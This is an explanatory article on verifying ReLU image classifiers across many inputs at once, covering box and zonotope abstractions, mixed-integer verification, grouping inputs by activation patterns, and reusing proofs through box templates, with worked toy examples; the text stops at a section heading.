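# Verifying a neural network on many inputs by grouping those it computes alike

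## What it costs to verify a network on many inputs

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. These proofs take a lot of computing time, and users usually want thousands of them, one for each image in a test set. The standard tools work out each proof from scratch, even where the network does nearly the same arithmetic on many of the images. A few methods look for that shared arithmetic and try to analyse it only once.

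Most of the evidence about these methods comes from small image classifiers for MNIST (28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). Bosman, Berger and colleagues acknowledge in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that current verifiers do not scale to networks with billions of parameters. Timings on these small classifiers are therefore weak evidence about the largest models.

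The classifiers are ReLU networks, built from layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to the result z. The neuron is on and outputs z when z is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The last layer has no ReLU and gives one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

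An image enters the network as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The ε-ball around an input x contains all inputs in which no coordinate differs from x by more than ε:

B(x) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j }

The network is locally robust at x if it gives every x′ in this ball the same class as x. A query consists of a region of inputs and a property that must hold on all of it. The most studied kind of query is local robustness around one image.

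An attack can prove that a network makes an error by finding a misclassified x′, but if it finds none, an error may still exist. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how often an attack misses errors on an MNIST network at ε = 0.4. Projected gradient descent, a strong standard attack, found errors for 39.22% of the test images. The exact figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed errors for nearly one image in ten.

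### Why designers want thousands of verdicts

A designer learns very little from knowing that a network is robust in one ε-ball. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) points out that designers would like to know how the network behaves around every relevant input. Nobody can formally describe which inputs are relevant, so designers use a test set instead. They compare networks by adversarial accuracy, the share of the test set on which a network is both correct and locally robust. This measure guarantees nothing about images outside the set.

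The individual verdicts matter as well as their total. Bosman and colleagues observe that two networks can have similar adversarial accuracy at a chosen ε while one of them tolerates much larger changes on many of its inputs. They therefore look for each input's critical ε, the largest value at which the proof still succeeds, by running several queries per image at different values of ε to narrow the range. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a traffic-sign dataset, they found that complete verification needed too much computation to give dependable results.

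Verifiers usually take inputs one at a time. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) describes existing verifiers as repeating the whole process independently for each input and each kind of perturbation. Because the queries are independent, a designer with more processors can run more of them in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work.

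Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen ran MIPVerify, an established exact verifier, on sets of 100 test images of a single class. Each set took between 1.7 and 36 hours, depending on the network and the class. For a network of only 600 ReLU neurons, verifying 100 images of the digit 1 took almost 34 hours, or about 20 minutes an image.

Verifiers have become faster, but harder networks still take them a long time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a GPU-based tool, won the yearly competition for verifiers. Kaulen ran it on 10,000 test-set queries for each of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, including 14.33% of those for the worst network. Those timeouts alone took about 830 hours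 of computing and produced no verdict. The competition itself scores each query separately, and the report mentions a batch-processing mode only as an idea for later years.

### Boxes and zonotopes

The faster of the two kinds of verifier pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, layer by layer. At each layer it computes an abstract shape, which is a simple set containing every value the layer can take for those inputs. The simplest shape is a box, which has one interval per neuron. To bound a weighted sum, the verifier combines the interval ends that make the sum smallest, then those that make it largest. To apply a ReLU, it replaces any negative end with zero.

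A network small enough to work by hand shows the procedure. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and four ReLU neurons in two layers:

- h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2)
- s = ReLU(h1 + h2) and r = ReLU(h1 − h2)
- m = s + r − 3

The output m is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds its rival's, and we want to prove that m stays above 0. The example uses two inputs, A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 4), each with ε = 0.5.

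| Quantity | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| x1, and so h1 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| x2, and so h2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| h1 + h2, and so s | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| h1 − h2 | 2 to 4 | −4 to −2 |
| r | 2 to 4 | 0 |
| m | 3 to 7 | 1 to 3 |

The margin is at least 3 throughout A's ball and at least 1 throughout B's, which proves both queries.

The lower bound of 3 for A is correct but loose. In A's ball the neuron r is always on, so the true margin is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 3 = 2·x1 − 3, which never falls below 4. A box bounds each neuron separately, without tracking how neurons vary together, so it added the smallest s, which occurs when x2 is small, to the smallest r, which occurs when x2 is large. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a starker example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the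 box runs from −1 to 1.

Zonotopes do keep such a record, by writing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms e1, e2 and so on, each of which varies between −1 and 1. For query A the inputs are x1 = 4 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 1 + 0.5·e2. Then s = 5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and r = 3 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2. The e2 terms cancel in the sum, leaving m = 5 + e1 − 3 + 3 = 5 + e1, which runs from 4 to 6, exactly the true range.

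Zonotopes lose precision at the ReLU. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z has a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and the zonotope passes through without loss. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, because its computed bounds allow it to be either on or off. The ReLU's graph then bends between l and u, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly. In the construction that Albarghouthi presents, the verifier covers the graph with a parallelogram of slope λ = u / (u − l) and adds a new noise term of size u(1 − λ)/2 to account for the extra area.

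Queries A and B have no unstable neurons. The input (2.25, 1.5), again with ε = 0.5, has one unstable neuron, r, which may be on or off because h1 − h2 ranges from −0.25 to 1.75. The true minimum margin is 0.5. Boxes give a lower bound of −0.25, which is too low to verify the input, but the zonotope's lower bound of 0.41 is enough.

A verifier that used only boxes would answer "unknown" on this query. Such a verifier is incomplete, meaning that it never confirms a false property but may fail to confirm a true one. Zonotope verifiers are also incomplete, because the slack from each unstable neuron carries forward into later layers. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen give an example from a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Of 88 correctly classified images, 69 had robust ε-balls, but the zonotope verifier DeepZ could prove only 56. A designer with only DeepZ's results could not tell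 which 13 of the 32 unproved images were robust. This makes comparisons between networks unreliable, since one network may score lower only because its robustness is harder to prove.

### Exact answers and the price of unstable neurons

A complete verifier, given enough time, always decides whether the property holds. For the input (2.25, 1.5), two cases cover the whole ball. If r is on, the margin m is 2·x1 − 3, which is at least 0.5 because x1 is at least 1.75. If r is off, x2 is at least as large as x1, so m = x1 + x2 − 3 is at least 2·x1 − 3, which is again at least 0.5.

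MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, hands this kind of case analysis to a general-purpose solver. It states the query as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and asks for a counterexample: an input in the ε-ball that the network misclassifies. If the constraints have no solution, the network is robust there. Weighted sums are linear already, and so are stable neurons, which reduce to y = z or y = 0. Each unstable neuron gets one binary variable a, equal to 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

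- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. Together, the two settings reproduce the ReLU exactly, without the parallelogram's slack.

The proof covers the network as a mathematical function, but a deployed network computes with rounded numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with a backdoor that depends on floating-point arithmetic. The verifier MIPVerify failed to detect some versions of the backdoor and wrongly certified a robust accuracy of 97%.

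Each binary variable doubles the number of cases, so k unstable neurons give 2ᵏ cases, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than 10³⁶ for 121. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. They also report that this growth occurs in practice when a solver simply enumerates the on and off cases, which limits that approach to very small networks.

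Solvers usually do much better than the worst case because they can discard many settings at once. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. If this looser problem has no counterexample, none of the settings it covers can have one. Tjeng and colleagues tested a convolutional MNIST network with about 121 unstable neurons per query at ε = 0.1. The solver explored fewer than two nodes of its search tree on average, with a median of zero.

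Verification time still follows the number of unstable neurons much more closely than the size of the network. A second network in the same tests had the same architecture as the first, with 4,804 ReLU neurons, but was trained differently. It averaged 546 unstable neurons and took 136 seconds a query, against 3.5 seconds for the first. In another pair, a network with 48,064 ReLU neurons took 46 seconds a query and one with 500 took 312 seconds, although each had around 300 unstable neurons. The unstable count doesn't explain that difference, but the verifier could rule out nearly seven rival classes before the search began on the larger network and none on the smaller one.

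The best current tools replace the general-purpose solver with fast bound computations on a GPU, but they keep the case analysis, and unstable neurons remain the source of the difficulty. When the bounds cannot settle a query, the tools split it into smaller cases, compute new bounds for each, and drop the cases in which the property is proved.

### The work that A and B have in common

The search often takes up little of the verification time. For the network that took 3.5 seconds a query, Tjeng and colleagues spent 3.44 seconds computing the bounds l and u and 0.08 seconds searching. Over the full MNIST test set, this came to about ten hours on eight processors, nearly all of it spent computing bounds for the same weights again for each image.

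In a control experiment, Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds once, for all possible images, and reused them for every query. Each query took about sixteen times as long in total as when they computed the bounds afresh. After a single preparation of about an hour, the time spent on bounds fell to 1.49 seconds per query, but the search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, because bounds that hold for every image are too loose to help much with any one of them. Any gain from sharing work therefore has to come from inputs that the network handles in similar ways.

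Queries A and B look like candidates for sharing work. Their inputs are so far apart that their ε-balls do not touch, yet the neuron s has the same bounds, 4 to 6, in both analyses, and only r behaves differently. The verifier still carried out every step twice. Researchers have proposed two main ways to avoid such repetition. Fischer and colleagues developed containment in an earlier proof, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen use joint verification.

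## What it means for two inputs to be computed alike

A designer could analyse two queries in full to find where they agree, as A and B do at the neuron s, but grouping is meant to avoid that work. Practical methods therefore estimate how alike two computations will be, using information that is easier to compute.

| Measure | What it compares | Work before any grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum pixel difference | The two images | One subtraction per pixel for each pair |
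| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images | Window statistics for each pair |
| LPIPS | Activations inside a second, already trained network | One pass through that network per image, then a comparison for each pair |
| Hamming distance between activation patterns | Which neurons are on in the network under verification | One pass per image, then one bit per neuron for each pair |
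| Distance between abstract shapes | The bounds at some layer | An analysis of every ε-ball up to that layer |

Only the last of these takes much time. A set of 100 images has 4,950 pairs, and comparing them takes very little time relative to hours of exact verification.

### Images that look alike

Two ε-balls overlap only if their centres differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared each MNIST test image with its nearest neighbour and found that even the closest pair differed by 0.33 in some pixel. Most pairs were much further apart. Therefore, no two balls overlap at ε = 0.1, the largest value in their experiments. A single box around two balls would be more than 0.33 wide in some pixel, compared with at most 0.2 for one ball, and would include many images that are in neither ball.

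SSIM and LPIPS are better guides to whether two images look alike to people, but they do not shrink the box that encloses a group. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tried enclosing each group in a box at the input layer, using 100 images of the digit 0, a small convolutional network and a ten-hour limit. With groups chosen by SSIM, the verifier processed 74 images and proved two robust. With LPIPS it processed 76 and proved two robust, and with activation patterns it processed 75 and proved one robust. Their full verifier, BaVerLy, took 1.36 hours to determine whether each of the 98 correctly classified images was robust.

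Unlike the failed variant, BaVerLy joins the balls at a middle layer, describes the group more exactly and rechecks any ball that causes trouble. Because the test combined these changes, we cannot tell which mattered most, but it shows that a better choice of images was not enough to make grouping work at the input.

### Activation patterns

BaVerLy groups images by what the network does with each one. An activation pattern is a list with one entry per ReLU neuron: 1 if the neuron is on for that input and 0 if it is off. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of entries in which they differ. As *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) points out, a program can compare two patterns with a bitwise exclusive-or, one of the fastest operations a processor has.

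With the toy network's neurons in the order h1, h2, s, r, input A has the pattern 1111 and input B has 1110. Their Hamming distance is 1.

The case for this measure rests on unstable neurons, the main source of difficulty in exact verification. Take a neuron that is on for one centre and off for another:

1. Its weighted sum z is positive at the first centre and negative at the second. For r, z is 3 at A and −3 at B.
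2. A convex region that holds both centres also holds the straight line between them. Since z changes continuously along that line, it passes through zero inside the region.
3. The neuron's lower bound over the region is therefore negative and its upper bound positive, which makes it unstable.
4. An exact verifier therefore needs a binary variable for it.

Step 3 holds even for a region made of two separate pieces, because one pair of bounds must still cover both values. So each differing bit marks a neuron that will be unstable in the group. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that this neuron may already be unstable in one of the balls alone, so grouping may not add an unstable neuron.

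A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within each region, the activation pattern is fixed and the network computes a single linear function. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) describes the Hamming distance between two inputs' patterns geometrically, as the smallest number of these regions that a path between the inputs must cross.

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) reports that in well-trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, almost every training image has its own pattern, but patterns of the same class lie close together. On one MNIST network, a standard clustering algorithm given only the patterns sorted the images into the right digits with 99.95% accuracy, but on another its accuracy was only 69.87%.

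This is weaker support for BaVerLy than it may seem, because BaVerLy groups only images that the network assigns to the same class. Images classified as 3s are already separated from those classified as 7s, so BaVerLy needs a measure that shows which 3s to group together. He and colleagues did not test whether their measure can do this.

### What a pattern leaves out

A pattern describes only the centre of a ball. The earlier input (2.25, 1.5) has the same pattern as A, 1111, so the Hamming distance between their patterns is zero. But r is always on in A's ball and unstable in the ball around (2.25, 1.5).

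Patterns also omit magnitudes. The patterns of A and B differ in one bit of four, but their boxes after the first layer are far apart. h1 runs from 3.5 to 4.5 for A and from 0.5 to 1.5 for B, and the ranges for h2 are swapped. In the smallest box containing both, h1 and h2 each run from 0.5 to 4.5. The joint proof fails because this box includes the point where both equal 0.5, which is in neither original box and has a margin m of −2.

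One layer later, the same two queries can share a box. In that box, s ranges from 4 to 6 and r from 0 to 4, so m is at least 1 and the proof succeeds. The patterns are the same in both attempts, so the Hamming distance cannot be used to predict that the first will fail.

Real networks show the same gap between on/off states and magnitudes. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) analysed many queries around the same image. In the early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, most neurons were stable across most of the queries. But the shape from an earlier proof seldom contained the shapes of new queries, apparently because the bounds themselves did not match.

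Das and colleagues also looked for neurons that, like r for A and B, are always on in one query and always off in another, but found none. However, all the queries in each of their sets surrounded a single image, so this result is weak evidence about groups of different images.

Another weakness is that the pattern includes every ReLU neuron in the network, although BaVerLy analyses the group together only after a chosen split layer. Up to that layer it analyses each ball separately, so a neuron there that is on for one image and off for another makes the group no harder to analyse. In the small convolutional MNIST network, only 100 of the 3,604 neurons come after the split layer, so about 97% of the bits describe neurons that BaVerLy never analyses jointly. Those bits can help only if images that agree early in the network also tend to agree later.

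Comparing abstract shapes would account for both the whole ball and the magnitudes. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen reject this because it would require analysing every ball separately, which defeats the purpose of grouping. Their objection seems too strong for shapes at the split layer, since BaVerLy already computes those bounds for every ball and could do so before forming its groups, though they did not test this option. Fischer and colleagues do cluster inputs by abstract shape, but they do it on training images as a preparatory step.

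### How much the choice of images matters

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared three measures inside BaVerLy on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.001. Each run covered 100 images of one class.

| Measure | Class 0 (minutes) | Class 1 (minutes) | Class 2 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | 64.3 | 118.6 | 52.2 |
| SSIM | 72.3 | 135.3 | 57.4 |
| LPIPS | 69.3 | 154.8 | 58.2 |

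Patterns did better every time, but only by a factor of 1.13 on average, so a measure that does not depend on the network being verified did nearly as well as one built for the purpose.

No experiment compares BaVerLy's groups with groups picked at random from the same class, so it is unclear how much of the time saved comes from similarity and how much from analysing the later layers once for several images of the same class. The closest evidence is a run on the first 100 test images of all classes, which gave BaVerLy about ten images per class and little choice about which to group. On the four networks where this run used the same ε as the experiment with 100 images of a single class, BaVerLy was still 2.6, 2.4, 1.6 and 1.6 times as fast as verifying the images one by one. The corresponding figures for the single-class experiment, with times added up over four classes, are 2.8, 2.5, 2.3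 and 2.1.

The comparison is rough because the images differ and a longer run gives BaVerLy more chances to learn a good group size. But if the saving came mainly from similarity within a class, the small sets should have done much worse.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also tested whether the distances within a group predict how long the group takes to verify. They formed groups of random sizes, up to 16, from all the 0s and 1s in the MNIST test set. For the digit 1, groups whose most distant pair differed in 70 bits took from one to nine minutes. Groups of eight took between four and six minutes, whatever their distances. BaVerLy therefore picks a group size first and then looks for similar images to fill the group.

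Group size was bound to affect the time somewhat, because each added ball needs its own analysis up to the split layer. The largest Hamming distance within a group is also a poor summary of the group. Any two of the patterns 100, 010 and 001 differ in only two bits, yet across three images with these patterns, all three neurons are on for some images and off for others. In a group of eight images whose largest distance is 70, anywhere from 70 to 280 neurons could vary in this way. Clustering also produced every group in the experiment, so no group was made up of really dissimilar images. The result is therefore evidence against the largest Hamming distance as a predictor of time, but much weaker evidence against similarity in general.

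### Why images of one class draw together

BaVerLy joins its balls at a middle layer because images of the same class tend to become more alike as they pass through a network. Good evidence from small classifiers supports this. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that classes separate more cleanly with every layer, at least on simple datasets such as MNIST. Fischer and colleagues observed that the activations of two similar-looking digits get closer from layer to layer.

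More recently, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (*Topological Neural Collapse*, 2026) trained ReLU networks with six hidden layers and divided the spread of activations within classes by the spread between class averages. In the last hidden layer, this ratio fell during training from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. In the trained networks, the ratio was lower in deeper layers.

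They also found that, by the end of training on both datasets, about a quarter of the last hidden layer's neurons were off for every training image of a given class, and most of these were on for some other class. Such neurons add nothing to the Hamming distance between the activation patterns of two training images of that class.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted how many times neurons switch on or off along the straight line between two inputs. Training reduced the count between inputs of the same class and raised it between inputs of different classes. They used a small table of breast cancer measurements, so the finding may not carry over to images.

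Verification is usually done under less favourable conditions than these. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and took their measurements on the training images. The CIFAR-10 network in BaVerLy's tests was trained for six epochs and classified 48% of test images correctly, so its classes are probably much less compact. The effect is also weaker on harder data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

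No theory yet accounts for the effect in ReLU networks. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that classes separate steadily from layer to layer, but only in networks without ReLUs, which have no activation patterns. The theory in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also covers only such networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen appeal to the information bottleneck principle, which says that networks discard details of an input that do not help predict its label. That would explain the general tendency, but it sets no limit on how far apart two particular images can be.

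A verifier works with abstract shapes, so it also needs more than close centres. Fischer and colleagues only conjecture that shapes move closer together as single activations do. They found that one query's shape contains another's more often in deeper layers. But shapes also grow looser with depth, and a looser shape contains more, so the shapes may not have moved closer.

### From distances to groups

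BaVerLy changes the size of its groups during the run. Common clustering algorithms such as k-means take the number of clusters as input, not their size, so Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen use hierarchical clustering. It starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. They chose complete linkage, which defines the distance between two clusters as the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. This prevents a chain of close neighbours from forming a cluster whose two ends have little in common.

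Suppose five images of the same digit have these Hamming distances:

| | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Q | | 60 | 90 | 85 |
| R | | | 30 | 50 |
| S | | | | 40 |

P and Q merge first, at distance 20, and then R and S, at 30. T is 50 from R and 40 from S, so it joins their cluster at the larger figure, 50. The last merge brings {P, Q} and {R, S, T} together at 100, the distance from P to T. The record of these merges is a tree called a dendrogram:

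- all five images (100)
  - {R, S, T} (50)
    - {R, S} (30)
    - T
  - {P, Q} (20)

To form a group of at most k images, BaVerLy walks down from the top of the tree, taking the first branch before the second, and stops at the first cluster that is small enough. It verifies that cluster as a group and deletes it from the tree. With k = 3, it takes {R, S, T} and then {P, Q}.

With k = 2, BaVerLy takes {R, S} first, although P and Q are closer to each other. T is then alone on its branch, so BaVerLy verifies it as a group of one before reaching {P, Q}. Groups are therefore sometimes smaller than requested, and the closest images do not always go first.

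The time needed to build the tree grows with the cube of the number of images. For 1,000 images, building it takes on the order of a billion steps, which is a short time compared with the hours that exact verification takes. For 10,000 images, it takes a thousand times as many steps. Building a separate tree for each of ten classes of 1,000 images takes about a hundredth of the work of building one tree for all 10,000.

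### Grouping neurons instead of inputs

Other work uses similar data to group neurons. In a table of activations with one row per image and one column per neuron, BaVerLy groups rows with similar patterns of on and off. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) groups columns with similar values, which belong to neurons that respond in nearly the same way to every image in a dataset. It clusters these neurons with k-means, keeps one from each cluster and gives it the combined outgoing weights of the rest. The resulting smaller network takes less time to verify, and a correction for the merging error then extends the proof to the original network.

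On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons, the verifier DeepPoly proved 197 of 200 images robust in 48 minutes. After Ashok and colleagues removed about 15% of the neurons, the whole procedure proved 195 in 36 minutes. When they removed 19%, DeepPoly still proved 196 images robust on the smaller network, but the correction was so large that none of those proofs carried over to the original network.

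*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) also merges neurons, but selects them by their weights and their effect on the output, so it needs no images. Both methods reduce the computation each query needs, but still run every query separately. In principle, a designer could first shrink a network this way and then group the inputs.

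## Reusing a proof when one query's values lie inside another's

Each layer of a network receives only the output of the layer before it. So if a verifier has proved a property for every combination of values in some region of a middle layer, the proof also covers any other query whose values at that layer stay inside the region, however different the inputs were. In 2022 Fischer and colleagues used this to reduce the work of verification.

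They call the relation proof subsumption. Suppose a verifier computes an abstract shape at every layer for two queries, Q1 and Q2. The proof of Q1 subsumes the proof of Q2 if, at some layer k,

shape of Q2 at layer k ⊆ shape of Q1 at layer k

The two input regions need not be nested. For example, a patch query lets an attacker set the pixels in one small square of an image to any values between 0 and 1 while all other pixels stay fixed. An ε-ball with ε = 0.1 around the same image allows a small change to every pixel, so neither region contains the other.

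One layer later, the patch may fit inside the ball. Take a neuron that averages 100 pixels, each with weight 0.01. A patch covering four of those pixels can move the average by at most 0.04, while the ball can move it by 0.1. But if a neuron depends mostly on a single pixel, a patch covering that pixel can move it more than the ball can. One such neuron is enough to prevent containment, because the patch has to fit inside the ball's shape at every neuron of the layer.

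Fischer and colleagues measured how often one query's values lie inside another's on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, trained to be robust and analysed with boxes. They took 1,000 images whose ε-balls the verifier could prove robust, placed two random 2-by-2 patches on each, and counted the patches whose box lay inside the ball's box.

| ε of the ball | Test images with a proved ball | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
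|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.7% | 61.4% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| 0.2 | 81.4% | 62.9% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

Containment becomes more common with depth, rising from 61% at layer 1 to 83% at layer 5 for the smaller ball. The larger ball contains more patches, but the verifier can prove it for fewer images. A good shape for reuse is therefore as large as the verifier can still prove.

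### From a proof to a template

A template is an abstract shape at a middle layer from which the verifier has already proved the property. For one image and a list of queries about it, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Build one or more templates at layer k, and prove the property for each by running the verifier from layer k to the output.
2. Run the verifier on the next query as far as layer k, which gives a shape S.
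3. Test whether S lies inside one of the templates. If it does, the property holds for this query and the verifier stops.
4. If S lies inside none of them, continue from S through the remaining layers as usual.

In the toy network, query A is the ball of radius 0.5 around (4, 1). Its box after layer 1 has h1 between 3.5 and 4.5 and h2 between 0.5 and 1.5. Stretching this box about its centre by a factor of 1.8 gives [3.1, 4.9] × [0.1, 1.9]. On the wider box, s is at least 3.1 + 0.1 = 3.2 and r is at least 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2, so the margin m is at least 3.2 + 1.2 − 3 = 1.4. The property still holds, so the wider box can serve as a template.

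A new query covers the ball of radius 0.5 around (4.3, 1.3). After layer 1, h1 runs from 3.8 to 4.8 and h2 from 0.8 to 1.8. Both intervals fit inside the template, so the verifier stops without computing s, r or m. Without the stretching, the query would not have matched, because h1 goes no higher than 4.5 in A's original box.

Query B fails the test because its h1 ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The verifier continues to layer 2 and proves B in the ordinary way, so the only extra work is the comparison.

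### Why a match is a proof

The argument for soundness is short. Suppose the shape S of a query lies inside a template T at layer k.

1. Take any input in the query's region. The verifier is sound, so the values that this input produces at layer k lie in S.
2. S lies inside T, so those values also lie in T.
3. The verifier has proved that every point of T leads to an output with the required property. The chosen input therefore has it too.

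This argument holds however T was found. A badly chosen template matches few queries and wastes time, but it cannot lead to a false confirmation as long as the verifier has proved it. The template and the query must concern the same property, so a template proved for the digit 3 is useless for a query about the digit 7.

The algorithm also has to confirm every query that the ordinary verifier would have confirmed. Matched queries are already confirmed. An unmatched query resumes from S, so it gets the usual verdict provided that stopping at layer k and resuming there gives the same final shape as an uninterrupted run. This holds for any verifier that computes each layer's shape only from the shapes before it, as verifiers using boxes or zonotopes do. For other verifiers, Fischer and colleagues suggest analysing unmatched queries again from the input, which keeps the precision but takes longer.

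Templates can also make a verifier more precise if a stronger verifier proves them. The earlier case analysis of the ball around (2.25, 1.5) lets us use the box with h1 between 1.75 and 2.75 and h2 between 1 and 2 as a template. Boxes alone cannot prove the ball of radius 0.4 around (2.2, 1.5), because they give m a lower bound of −0.1. But after layer 1 that ball has h1 between 1.8 and 2.6 and h2 between 1.1 and 1.9, which fits inside the template, so a verifier that uses only boxes can now confirm it. Fischer and colleagues aim only at speed and leave such gains in precision to future work.

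Their method therefore has the same limits as the verifier it uses. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen object that templates are tied to abstract shapes and so to incomplete verification.

### Why templates are boxes

The verifier runs the containment test on every query, and it checks a query that matches nothing against every template. The test must therefore take much less computation than analyzing the layers it might let the verifier skip.

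If the template is a box, the query's shape lies inside it exactly when, at every neuron, the query's lower bound is no lower than the template's and its upper bound is no higher. Checking this takes two comparisons per neuron, or 400 for a layer of 200 neurons. If the query's shape is a zonotope, the verifier first finds its bounds by adding up the sizes of the noise terms at each neuron. Using these bounds never misses a match, because a set lies inside a box if and only if its bounding box does.

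It is easy to check whether a shape lies inside a box because a box is defined by a list of inequalities. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) notes that checking containment takes only polynomial time when inequalities describe the outer shape. A program can maximize each inequality's left-hand side over the inner shape, then compare the result with that inequality's limit.

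A zonotope template would fit the set of provable values more closely, but a zonotope is described by a centre and noise terms, not a list of inequalities, and deciding whether one contains another is coNP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that listing the corners is essentially the best general method, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which here is the number of neurons in the layer.

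The proof by Froese and colleagues relies on a correspondence between zonotope containment and exact verification of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. An exact containment test against a zonotope template could therefore be as hard as a complete proof, but would save only a fast, incomplete analysis of a few layers.

Some containment tests need less computation but can miss matches. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) gives linear conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for containment. Checking such conditions requires solving a linear program. Fischer and colleagues considered a linear programming solver too computationally demanding for a related case, polyhedral templates, even though the theoretical complexity was low.

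As a compromise, the zonotope verifier DeepZ analyses every query, and only the template is a box. Unmatched queries keep the full precision of zonotopes, but because the templates are boxes, they have to be smaller than they otherwise could be.

### Making the box as large as possible

Ideally, a small set of templates would contain as many of the queries as possible while the property still held on each template. Fischer and colleagues do not try to find the best set, since even checking one candidate exactly is an NP-complete problem. They start from an ε-ball around the image and run two binary searches:

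1. Find the largest ε for which DeepZ can still prove the ball.
2. Take that ball's zonotope at layer k and replace it with its bounding box.
3. Find the largest factor by which the box can be scaled about its centre so that DeepZ can still prove the property from layer k onward.

The last search is necessary because a bounding box may include values that the zonotope excluded. For the input (3, 1) in the toy network with ε = 1, the zonotope at layer 2 has s = 4 + e1 + e2 and r = 2 + e1 − e2, so the margin m = 3 + 2·e1 is at least 1. The bounding box has s between 2 and 6 and r between 0 and 4, so it contains the point s = 2, r = 0, where m is −1. No input in the ball produces that point, because s equals 2 only when h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, and then r is also 2. Scaling the box by 0.7 keeps s at 2.6 or more and r at 0.6 or more, so m is at least 0.2 and the box is a usable template.

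The factor can also exceed 1, as it did for A. The search for A could have gone beyond 1.8 to just under 2.5, because the lower bound on m doesn't reach zero until 2.5.

Neither search is certain to find the true maximum. DeepZ's treatment of unstable neurons is not monotonic, so it can fail at one ε and succeed at a larger one. Some templates may be smaller than necessary, but none is unsound, because DeepZ proves each one before the algorithm uses it.

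Using one scale factor for the whole layer is a bigger restriction. At layer 2, A and B can share a box with s from 4 to 6 and r from 0 to 4, but scaling cannot turn A's box, where r runs from 2 to 4, into that one. Enlarging A's box until r reaches 0 also lowers the minimum of s to 2, and the proof fails. A template built from both inputs could have the right shape.

Creating templates at several layers takes little more computation than creating just one, because the verifier searches for ε only once. It then checks each query against the earliest layer's template first, and tries the next template only if the query's values don't fit inside that one.

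### Patches on a single image

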